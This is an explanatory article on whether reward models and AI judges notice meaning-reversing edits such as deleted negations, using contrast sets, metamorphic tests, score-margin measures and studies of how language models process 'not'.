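# Do reward models and AI judges notice small edits that reverse an answer's meaning?

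## How AI answers are scored, and what a meaning-reversing edit is

Reward models and AI judges are automatic scorers that grade the answers of language models. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to output a number for how good an answer is. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Judges now influence benchmark scores, the selection of training data, reward signals and deployment decisions, among other things, according to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), which describes a method for testing them.

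Changing a single word can make a right answer wrong. "Do not combine these drugs" and "do combine these drugs" differ by one word and have the same topic and tone. A scorer that responds mostly to what the two texts share will give them similar scores. We can work out how this could happen from how scores are produced, but how often real scorers do it has to be measured.

### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

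To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives this as the default design. The score can therefore reflect a "not" in the answer only if that final state preserves the word's effect on the meaning.

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another model) preferred. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to preferences. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

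P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. A score difference of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that the first answer is preferred over the second, a difference of 1 to about 73%, and a difference of 3 to about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against using it as an absolute measure.

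The useful measure for an edited answer is the margin, which is the original's score minus the edited version's score. If the original was the better answer, a positive margin means the model ranked the two correctly, but a margin of 0.1 amounts to a preference of only 52 to 48. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) criticizes reward model tests in general because a count of correct rankings does not show when a model ranked answers correctly with "dangerously low confidence".

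Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The last step maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is β times the KL divergence. Only the reward model separates good answers from bad in this objective, so if it gives a correct answer and its reversal the same score, the language model gets no extra reward for the correct one.

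Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give the derivation in a compact form. The RLHF problem has an exact solution, and in that solution the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, and π_ref the probability under the starting model. Inside the Bradley-Terry formula the prompt term cancels, which leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs:

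−log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. During training, the probability of the preferred answer often falls along with that of the rejected one, a side effect called likelihood displacement. A model trained this way also contains an implicit reward, so researchers can use it to score answers. Zang and colleagues count such models as one family of reward model, alongside those with a scoring layer and those that write a verdict as text.

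### AI judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms of AI judging that are still standard. In pointwise grading, the judge scores a single answer. In pairwise grading, it compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-based grading, it also sees a correct answer or a source document.

The form of scoring matters a good deal for small edits. A pointwise judge never sees the other version, so it has no cue to look at the word that changed. Zheng and colleagues warned that this form may miss subtle differences between particular pairs. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, rounding can also hide a slight preference. A pairwise judge sees both versions, but the order of presentation distorts its verdicts most when the answers are nearly identical. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges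 two similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 returned a consistent verdict for 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 for 24%. Those models are long out of date, but it is still sensible to ask in both orders.

A reference answer helps most when the judge would otherwise have to supply the facts itself. On ten maths questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 judged an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

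### What counts as a reversal

A meaning-reversing edit changes one or a few words so that a text asserts or does the opposite. In strict logic, two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) found this test too strict for ordinary language and instead counted two statements as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory under this definition, even though each might have sold the other a boat.

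The edits take several forms:

- Someone inserts or deletes "not".
- An antonym replaces a word. De Marneffe and colleagues have capital punishment as a "catalyst" for crime in one text and a "deterrent" in the other.
- Two parties swap roles, as when "Santer succeeded Delors" becomes "Delors succeeded Santer".
- A sign or an inequality flips: "at least 5 mg" becomes "at most 5 mg", or a minus becomes a plus halfway through a calculation.
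- Compliance turns into refusal. "Here are the steps" becomes "I can't give you the steps". This edit changes what the answer does for the user, and neither version need be false.

Some forms are easier to detect than others. De Marneffe and colleagues called negation, antonyms and mismatched numbers the easy cases, because software could often find them from word lists without understanding the whole sentence. Swapped roles and clashes that depend on world knowledge needed a much better model of what the sentence meant. So a scorer that has only learned to react to the word "not" can appear to understand reversals. Negation accounted for only 17.6% of the 131 contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues collected from news articles, Wikipedia and similar sources, while conflicting numbers accounted for 29%.

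Some reversals contain no negative word. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite documents so that each supported the opposite of an original claim. One rewrite changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". It can also be hard to tell whether an edit is a true reversal. When a second language model checked whether each original claim and its negation could both be true, it agreed with the first model about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, but two human annotators accepted 90% and 78% of a sample as real contradictions.

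### One piece of advice, edited twice

Consider this answer to a patient's question:

"You should not combine ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they raise the risk of bleeding."

The advice is sound. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, from Britain's NHS, tells patients not to take ibuprofen with it unless a doctor has agreed, for the same reason. *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), a Danish study of 51,794 patients on various blood thinners, puts the rate of bleeding during ibuprofen use at 1.79 times the rate without ibuprofen or similar painkillers.

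Deleting "not" produces "You should combine ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they raise the risk of bleeding." This turns the warning into a dangerous recommendation, but the stated reason no longer supports it, since a higher risk of bleeding is a reason to avoid the combination. A coherent reversal also requires changing "raise" to "lower": "You should combine ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they lower the risk of bleeding."

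A scorer could easily catch the first version and miss the second. Catching the first takes only the common knowledge that bleeding is bad and some sensitivity to advice that doesn't fit the reason given for it. The second version reads smoothly and is internally consistent, so a scorer can detect the error only with the relevant pharmacology or a reference that contains it. A low score for the first version is therefore weak evidence that the scorer would catch the second, which is more persuasive.

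Some experimental evidence is consistent with the idea that judges penalise an edit partly because it clashes with the text around it. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in passages from Wikipedia by inserting "not", swapping a name, or exchanging "and" and "or". Seven language models, most of them recent, rated from 0 to 100 how similar each altered passage was to the original. In some trials the sentence kept its own surroundings, and in others the surroundings came from an unrelated article. Unrelated surroundings raised the similarity score in 19 of 21 combinations of model and edit, by up to 9.7 points, and the effect was largest for negation.

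I would not rely too heavily on this study, because its judges saw the original and rated similarity to it, whereas a grader rates quality.

Aksoy and colleagues also tested only negations that added a "not", so they could not tell whether the judges understood the negated sentence or treated any new "not" as a serious change. A judge that reacts only to an added "not" would miss the edit in the ibuprofen example, which removes one.

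### Three ways to miss a reversal

The scorer may fail to detect the negation. Its internal states for the two versions are then almost the same, so the margin between their scores is close to zero and its sign is unreliable. This can happen in search systems. Abrishamchian and colleagues tested two retrievers that turn each text into a vector and rank documents by vector similarity. These retrievers scored the original document above its reversed version in 56% and 52% of pairs, close to chance. BM25, an old method that matches words, did so in 69% of pairs, and in 84% where the edit was smallest. Near-equal scores are less of a fault in a retriever than in a grader, because a retriever measures relevance and both versions are on topic. However, a standard reward model also computes its score from a single vector.

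A second possibility is that the scorer detects the negation but cannot identify which version is true. The margin may then be large, but its sign would depend on something other than the facts, such as a general tendency to score cautious advice higher. That tendency would give the right result for ibuprofen but the wrong one for paracetamol. The NHS describes paracetamol as safe to take with warfarin at a low dose, so inserting "not" before "safe" makes the false version the more cautious one. A test made up only of deleted warnings would not reveal this problem.

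A scorer with the relevant knowledge may still fail to use it while grading. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 solved when asked directly, but graded wrongly after reading the incorrect answers. A reference answer helps both when the scorer lacks the knowledge and when it fails to use it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends one for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

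Finally, other features may dominate the score even when the scorer can identify the right answer. The handbook's sample prompt for pointwise grading has the judge give one score from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", and the coherent reversal is as clear as the original. Training data can produce the same imbalance in a reward model. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that labelers may reward confidence even in wrong answers.

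Edited pairs can make this failure look smaller than it is. The two versions share their style and length, so those features mostly cancel in the margin, leaving a small difference in favor of the correct version. Suppose a scorer adds 0.2 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a friendly, detailed explanation. It will rank every original above its reversal, but it will also rank a friendly, detailed reversal above a terse correct answer.

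*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* has a case that probably belongs here.

 

In that study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took a Polish legal exam, and both GPT-4o and the human examining committee graded their written work. GPT-4o's prompt included the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for style and language were close to the committee's, but it rated the legal reasoning far higher than the committee did and largely overlooked the errors the committee listed. Because the prompt contained the correct analysis, missing information is not a good explanation for these results, though GPT-4o may have failed to apply the analysis.

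All three failures can produce the same tie on a 10-point scale, but each needs a different fix. Researchers can tell them apart in an AI judge by asking it first whether the two texts conflict, then which one is true, and only then for a grade. A reward model that outputs a single number can't answer these questions, so researchers have to infer the cause from how its score margins vary across many kinds of edit.

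### When equal scores are right

Some edits that reverse an answer's meaning should not change its score. If a user asks for an opinion on a film, neither "it is worth seeing" nor "it is not worth seeing" is the better answer unless the user has given a standard to judge by. Preference labels on such questions record taste, and reasonable annotators disagree.

Other edits change the negative words but keep the meaning. "No bullet penetrated" and "a bullet did not penetrate", a pair from de Marneffe and colleagues, put the negation in different places but mean the same thing. "You should avoid combining ibuprofen with warfarin" contains no "not" but gives the same advice as the original. A scorer that gives different scores to two such versions is responding to wording, so its score gaps on real reversals deserve less trust.

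How much an edit should change a score also depends on what the scorer is meant to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao give the example of added detail, which should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. By the same reasoning, a scorer of fluency should give the ibuprofen warning and its coherent reversal equal scores, because both are good English. A scorer of accuracy or safety should give them very different scores.

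## Building edited pairs and measuring the response to them

Before AI judges came into use, researchers developed the method of using small edits to test classifiers and question-answering systems. Each test item has a correct answer, so it is easy to tell when the system fails. A scorer's grade usually has no correct value, so later researchers had to adapt the method.

### Contrast sets

A model can do well on an ordinary test by learning the habits of the people who wrote it. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the first sentence implies the second, so a model can gain accuracy by answering "no" when those words appear, without comparing the sentences. Test items by the same writers won't reveal this shortcut.

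Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed slightly editing test items so that the correct label changes. In one of their examples, "Should uniforms be worn at school" becomes "Should uniforms be banned at school", so an argument against the first proposal becomes an argument for the second. The rest of the item stays the same, including any accidental cue. A model that relies on the cue therefore answers both versions the same way and gets one wrong.

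The local decision boundary around an item x is the set of nearby items together with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures how different two items are, and ε sets how far an item may be from x. A contrast set is a sample from this set, usually of items whose label differs from that of x. Nobody has a good formula for d when the items are written in ordinary language, so Gardner and colleagues let experts decide what counts as a small change. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original.

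The editors were researchers who knew each dataset well and in most cases had built it. Gardner and colleagues advise first listing the phenomena that a dataset should test, then editing without looking at a model's outputs, since those would bias the edits toward one model's weaknesses. An edit typically took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items.

They did this for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the best of the time on each. Scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Four of the ten were:

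| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: reasoning about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The edited items were not much harder for people. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

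Contrast consistency is useful because guessing scores close to zero on it. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is a reading test of 14,182 questions about passages that contain a negation, each with three edited versions of the passage. Always giving the most common answer was right 47.8% of the time but got all four versions right for only 1.4% of questions. The best model reached 73.3% accuracy and 42.2% consistency, while people reached 91.9% and 81.6%.

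However, consistency also falls as sets get larger. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all of five versions right only 59% of the time. Consistency figures are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size, and they are more informative when broken down by edit. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) reports results by edit for 350 families of five logic questions. GPT-5.4-mini, without extra reasoning, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got every question right in only 60.3% of the families. It answered both the original and a passive-voice rewrite correctly in 98.7% of cases, compared with 84.6% for a double negation and 72.4% for a contrapositive (turning "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining"). The passive-voice result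 suggests that rewording alone had little effect on accuracy. These models were answering questions, and a model could do better or worse when grading someone else's answer.

A contrast set can show that a model fails but not that it succeeds, because no set covers every nearby edit. For example, a scorer that catches every deleted "not" may still miss a swap of two names.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) used a similar procedure a year earlier, with crowd workers instead of experts. Workers revised film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and others added sarcasm or weakened the praise. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews classified 80% of original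 reviews correctly but only 51% of revised ones, which is about as accurate as guessing. The accuracy of BERT, an early pretrained language model, fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. When two workers reversed the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%. A test with one reversal per answer therefore covers only one of many possible reversals.

### From correct labels to expected changes

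CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced, uses three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a simple example with a known answer. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output alone, such as replacing one city's name with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the sentiment rose by more than 0.1.

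Invariance and directional tests require only an expected relation between two outputs, not a correct label for either. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where a tester may know how a program's output should change when the input changes without knowing what the output should be. This suits reward models well, since we can often say that an answer's reversal deserves a lower score even though nobody can say that the answer itself deserves exactly 4.2.

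Ludwick and Hsiao's system, SANE, automates metamorphic testing for AI judges. A language model, Claude Opus 5, reads the judge's instructions, its code and some sample inputs, then lists the abilities the judge needs. For each ability, it writes recipes, each containing an edit and the relation that should hold between the scores before and after the edit. It then applies each recipe to real texts.

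One ability it listed for a toxicity scorer was recognising insults that contain no profanity. The recipe adds belittling language to a neutral text. In the resulting test case, a dry passage about a neighborhood energy program gains a remark that the local association functions "at roughly the level of a daycare room". The expected relation is

s(edited) ≥ s(original) − ε,

where s is the toxicity score and ε allows for random variation between runs.

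Automatic generation can go wrong at each step, so Ludwick and Hsiao check three things. We illustrate these checks with the ibuprofen warning and the recipe "delete 'not' and expect a lower score".

1. Does the recipe fit the purpose of the scorer? It fits a scorer of accuracy but not a scorer of fluency. In SANE, 81% of recipes passed this check.
2. Does the new text carry out the edit? It does not if the generator deleted "not" but also changed "combine" to "avoid combining", which preserves the warning. Of the cases made from suitable recipes, 71% passed.
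3. Does the expected relation apply to this particular text? It does not if the original advice was wrong to begin with, because the reversal may then be an improvement. About 99% of the remaining cases passed.

Overall, about 57% of the potential cases were valid. Three runs of GPT-5.2 decided each check by majority vote, with no human review, so these rates include any errors GPT-5.2 made.

Across five scorers, SANE produced 108 distinct recipes that suited their scorer. The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool with a fixed library of edits, produced seven. Counting distinct recipes somewhat favors SANE, because a fixed library reuses the same recipes for every scorer. Counting each suitable pairing of a recipe with a scorer gives 108 for SANE and 25 for the harness, or 77 and 21 after the checks on individual cases.

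To check whether the tests separate good judges from bad ones, Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by how many faithfulness tests they passed, where a summary is faithful if its source supports it. They then ranked the models by how well their scores distinguished faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a benchmark with human labels. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.852 for SANE's tests and 0.100 for the harness's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Judges of quite different quality all passed most of the harness's tests. This is good evidence for tests tailored to a scorer, although it covers one criterion and only 11 models.

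The toxicity relation would be too weak for testing reversals, because a scorer that ignored the insult would give both texts the same score and pass. CheckList's directional tests have the same problem. A reversal test has to require a real drop in the score, and the test's designer has to decide how large that drop should be.

### Four measures and an example

For each pair, take the margin between the correct original and its reversal. Also score a paraphrase control, an edit of similar size that keeps the meaning. Four measures then describe the scorer:

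- Directional accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Judges that grade in whole numbers often give ties, which are best reported separately.
- The mean margin is the average over all pairs. It is in the scorer's own units, so it can't be compared directly between reward models.
- The standardised margin is the mean margin divided by the spread of the score changes under paraphrase. It has no units, so it allows comparisons between scorers.
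- The flip rate is the share of edits that change a decision based on the score, such as pass or fail, or a win over a fixed rival answer. It should be high for reversals and close to zero for paraphrases.

Consider an invented judge that grades medical answers out of 10, with each grade averaged over several runs. Ten answers contain a correct warning, and deleting "not" reverses it. The margins are

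0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1.

Nine of the ten are positive, so directional accuracy is 90%. The mean margin is 0.24.

Now someone paraphrases the ten originals, for example by changing "should not combine" to "should avoid combining". The grades of the originals minus those of the paraphrases are

0.9, −0.7, 0.4, −1.1, 0.6, −0.3, 0.8, −0.9, 0.5 and −0.2.

The grade changes from harmless rewording average zero, and their spread (the square root of the mean squared change) is 0.70. Reversing the advice changes the grade by 0.24, so the standardised margin is 0.24 / 0.70, or about 0.34. Harmless rewording typically moves the grade almost three times as much as reversing the advice does.

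If the originals scored between 7 and 8.5 and the pass mark is 6, all ten reversed answers still pass. The flip rate is then 0%, even though directional accuracy is 90%.

The effects of wording mostly cancel out within these pairs, but in practice judges usually compare answers that were written separately. If differences in wording add normally distributed noise with a spread of 0.70, a correct answer will outscore a separately worded wrong one only about 63% of the time.

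Deleting "not" also lowers the score by a suspiciously similar amount in every answer, as it would if the judge gave a small bonus for the word itself. Ten pairs are far too few for a real test, since 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 350 families, Gu and Chen's figure of 60.3% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

### Separating the word "not" from its meaning

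A scorer that added a point for every "not" would get a perfect score on a test where every edit removed a "not" from a warning. It would score 50% if half of the edits instead inserted a "not" into correct advice.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turned this idea into a general requirement. In a fair test of language understanding, they argue, no single word should carry information about the correct label. With two equally common labels, each should apply to half of the items that contain "not". To check a dataset, let p be the share of those items with a given label and n their number, and compute

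z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

If 70 of 100 answers containing "not" are the better ones, z is 4, far more than chance would explain. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the imbalance. Suppose an editor who comes across a wrong answer containing "not" discards it half of the time and picks another. The share of correct answers among those with "not" then settles at two thirds, however many the editor collects.

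Balancing insertions and deletions deals with the simplest shortcut, but a scorer could also have learned that "avoid" signals good advice. A better design includes several ways of expressing each meaning:

| Edit | Text | Advice | Uses of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | You should not combine them. | Sound | 1 |
| Deleted negation | You should combine them. | Dangerous | 0 |
| Antonym | You should avoid combining them. | Sound | 0 |
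| Negated antonym | You should not avoid combining them. | Dangerous | 1 |
| Double negation | It is not true that you should not combine them. | Dangerous | 2 |

Replacing a word with its negated antonym is an especially informative edit because it adds a "not" without changing the meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues tested models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, never failed when adding "not" changed the meaning, as between becoming "a biased person" and becoming "a person who is not biased". But it failed 88.6% of the time when the questions were about becoming "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which mean the same thing. It had probably learned to treat an extra "not" as a sign of different meaning, which the first test alone would not have revealed.

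Double negations need their own control. They are clumsy, so a scorer may lower the score for style even if it fails to detect the change in meaning. One possible control is "It is definitely true that you should not combine them", which is about as clumsy but keeps the warning.

Another option is to move the negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) gives the example of changing "He didn't go to the store, but he went to the park" to "He went to the store, but he didn't go to the park". Both contain the same words, so counting words can't distinguish them. *ScoNe* (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023) presents contrast sets of six examples with up to two negations, where none, one or both affect the correct label. A model that reacts to every negation fails on the examples where the negation is irrelevant.

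Most tests also use few negative words. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) says that earlier work on improving how models handle negation focused on "not", "n't" and "never". Tan and Blanco collected 214 negative expressions, of which 167 negate with a prefix or suffix, such as "unable" and "careless", and 11 are phrases such as "no longer". They then trained BERT further to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Its accuracy on Ravichander and colleagues' test rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the training used prefixes and suffixes, and to 48.3% when it used single words such as "not". The gains are small, but they suggest that what a model learns from one kind of negation carries over unevenly to others. A test of scorers should therefore include "unsafe" and "no longer safe" as well as "not safe".

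### Flawed edits and flawed checks

Reversing one sentence often makes it contradict the rest of the answer, as in the ibuprofen example, where "not" was the only change. Ravichander and colleagues had their workers also edit any other part of the passage that no longer fit. This removes the contradiction but makes the edit larger, so the two versions differ in more than the reversed fact. It makes sense to test both kinds of edit and report the results separately.

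A genuine reversal may also leave the correct answer unchanged. When workers undid the negation in a passage, the answer changed for only 77.7% of the questions. Including the other questions in an average can make a model look better than it is. On questions that the best model in that study had answered correctly for the original passage, it was right again 91% of the time if moving the negation left the answer unchanged, but only 63% of the time if the answer changed.

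Editing can leave detectable traces in a text. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A scorer might therefore mark a reversal down because it reads as if it had been edited. In Ravichander and colleagues' data, a similar classifier identified the type of edit only slightly better than chance, so careful editing can largely avoid the problem. It also helps if the same editor writes the paraphrase controls, because they will then carry similar traces.

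Editors also tend to repeat the same kinds of edits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) warns that workers who rely on simple patterns change only a few of the features that determine a label. The paper is about training data, but a test built from such edits would also leave the other features unchecked.

Automatic editing takes less work but is less reliable. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues advised against it for edits that change the label, because a program usually can't make such an edit correctly unless it can already do the task. Language models have since become much better at this, but 29% of the cases from SANE's suitable recipes still did not contain the intended edit. FBI, a benchmark for AI judges, checked all 2,400 of its edited cases by hand.

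Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found that giving that checking to a language model as well can bias a test in the models' favor. They used 348 English and 1,693 Quebec French sentence pairs that native speakers had already judged. In each pair, one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. They had three recent language models from different developers validate the pairs, and they tested ten smaller open models on them.

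The main validator, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rejected some labels that most native speakers supported. The ten models scored 18.9 points lower on those pairs than on pairs whose labels both the validator and most native speakers accepted. Removing every pair the validator rejected raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random had no effect. In a Dutch replication with the method fixed in advance, the gap was 13.4 points and the gain over random removal was 1.6 points. The validators also missed many bad labels. When they chose the better sentence in each English pair, they caught 9% to 20% of the labels that native speakers rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%.

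Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models tend to make the same mistakes because they learn from similar text, though they did not test this. Their pairs concern grammar, so the effect may differ in size for reversed answers, but the same mechanism could easily operate there. A validator that overlooks a subtle reversal will reject the pair as invalid, and a scorer built on a similar model is likely to overlook it too. Abrishamchian and colleagues' second language model, for instance, rejected many contradictions that human annotators accepted. The effect matters more for absolute scores than for rankings, which barely changed in the English and French data. Tang and Qu recommend sending rejected pairs to several human judges instead of deleting them, because many are valid pairs that models find hard.

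## How language models process negation

Developers build reward models and AI judges from language models, so a weakness in how language models handle "not" could carry over to the scores. Early language models often ignored the word. It usually affects recent ones, but in many tests the effect is too weak to change the answer.

### Early models and the metrics built on them

BERT predicts missing words. Ettinger (2020) gave it sentences that left out the category a thing belongs to, then added "not". BERT made the same kind of prediction both times, so it would complete both "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" with "bird". Kassner and Schütze (2020) found much the same, although BERT gave correct completions after further training on classifying negated statements. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation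 Systems*, review these experiments and find the same problem in learned text metrics such as BERTScore and BLEURT, which use a model like BERT to score a machine-written text against a human-written reference.

Simple word overlap shows why leaving out "not" barely lowers a score. Suppose the reference answer is "You should not combine ibuprofen with warfarin". All six words of the dangerous answer "You should combine ibuprofen with warfarin" appear in the reference, and they cover six of its seven words. The F-score, the usual average of those two shares, is 0.92. The faithful paraphrase "Avoid taking ibuprofen with warfarin" scores only 0.50, because three of its five words appear in the reference, and they cover three of its seven.

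BERTScore measures the similarity between word vectors instead of counting exact matches. These vectors depend on context, so the vector for "combine" could change when "not" comes before it. But if BERT barely changes that vector, six near-perfect matches still outweigh one missing word. Metrics that compare a single vector for each sentence have a similar weakness.

Anschütz and colleagues tried to fix this with training data. Their CANNOT dataset has 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated and half paraphrased. Most of the negated pairs come from Wikipedia claims and their refutations. A rule-based program made others by adding or deleting a negation ("I have never been to Paris" becomes "I have been to Paris"). They labelled negated pairs 0 and paraphrases 1, and mixed in human-rated translations so that the metric would still detect other errors. They then trained a small version of BLEURT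 on this data and called it NegBLEURT.

DEMETR is a benchmark that introduces one error at a time into translations. On a measure of how strongly a metric's score responds to these errors, NegBLEURT reached 0.93 for negations, compared with 0.15 for the established BLEURT-20. For antonyms, the figures were 0.38 and 0.09. The two metrics start from different base models, so the new data may not explain the whole gap.

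Testing the same sentence-embedding model before and after training on CANNOT gives a cleaner comparison. Its response to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, but its response to a replaced name fell from 0.12 to 0.04, and its average score on search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1. Training on one kind of reversal can evidently make a model less sensitive to another change that matters.

Not every study found that metrics miss negation. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested similar metrics on a range of synthetic errors, including negated sentences. The failures they list include truncated and repetitive text but not negation. But a metric passed their test if its score kept falling, even slightly, as they added more errors, so it could pass and still give a reversed sentence a high score.

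### A reaction that does not reach the output

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, separate whether a model reacts to "not" from whether it answers correctly. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has one answer that fits the plain prompt ("frog") and one that fits the negated prompt ("mammal"). A model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable word. Let

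g = logit(mammal) − logit(frog).

The model is accurate on the negated prompt if g is above zero. It is sensitive to the negation if g is higher on the negated prompt than on the plain one. If adding "not" raises g from −6 to −1, the model has responded strongly and in the right direction, but it still scores "frog" above the alternative.

This happened often in the six open models tested, which included Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. Accuracy was 92% to 97% on plain prompts but 45% to 58% on negated ones, while sensitivity was 95% to 98%.

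Zhou and colleagues followed the reaction through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B to find where it gets lost. Within the first few layers, attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information between positions in a text, carry information about "not" to the word it negates. Around layer 14, attention carries the combined meaning to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. For more than 80% of prompts, the output of the middle layers favored words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30%, it also suppressed words related to the original phrase. The model therefore builds a representation of what "not gas" means, in addition to suppressing "gas".

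Other heads, around layer 17, work against this by promoting words that commonly go with "amphibian" even when "not" precedes it. When Zhou and colleagues cut the later attention layers off from the rest of the prompt, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. The higher figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best cut-off point for each model, chosen on the same prompts. The study covers only explicit negations, not words such as "unhappy" or "seldom".

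### Repeating the excluded answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested models including two recent commercial ones. They took questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, and negated them by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city other than Madrid would be a suitable answer. The answer change rate is the share of questions a model originally answered correctly for which it gives a different answer after negation.

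The average rate ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 62.6% for Gemma 3 27B. In all other cases, the model repeated the answer the question excluded. The table gives averages for four of the eight models, with results on one benchmark of each type.

| Model | Average | Facts (PopQA) | Reasoning (SynthWorlds) | Images (GQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 68.2% | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 66.3% | 34.9% | 73.7% |
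| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 55.3% | 31.6% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 43.3% | 32.2% | text only |

These rates probably overstate the trouble models have with ordinary negation. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may reasonably treat the question as a mistake and answer the one the user seems to have meant.

Models were more likely to repeat an answer they were supposed to avoid when they had been more confident in it. They also tended to give the same replacements, such as "Paris" for a capital, and were especially likely to fail when the usual replacement was itself the answer to avoid.

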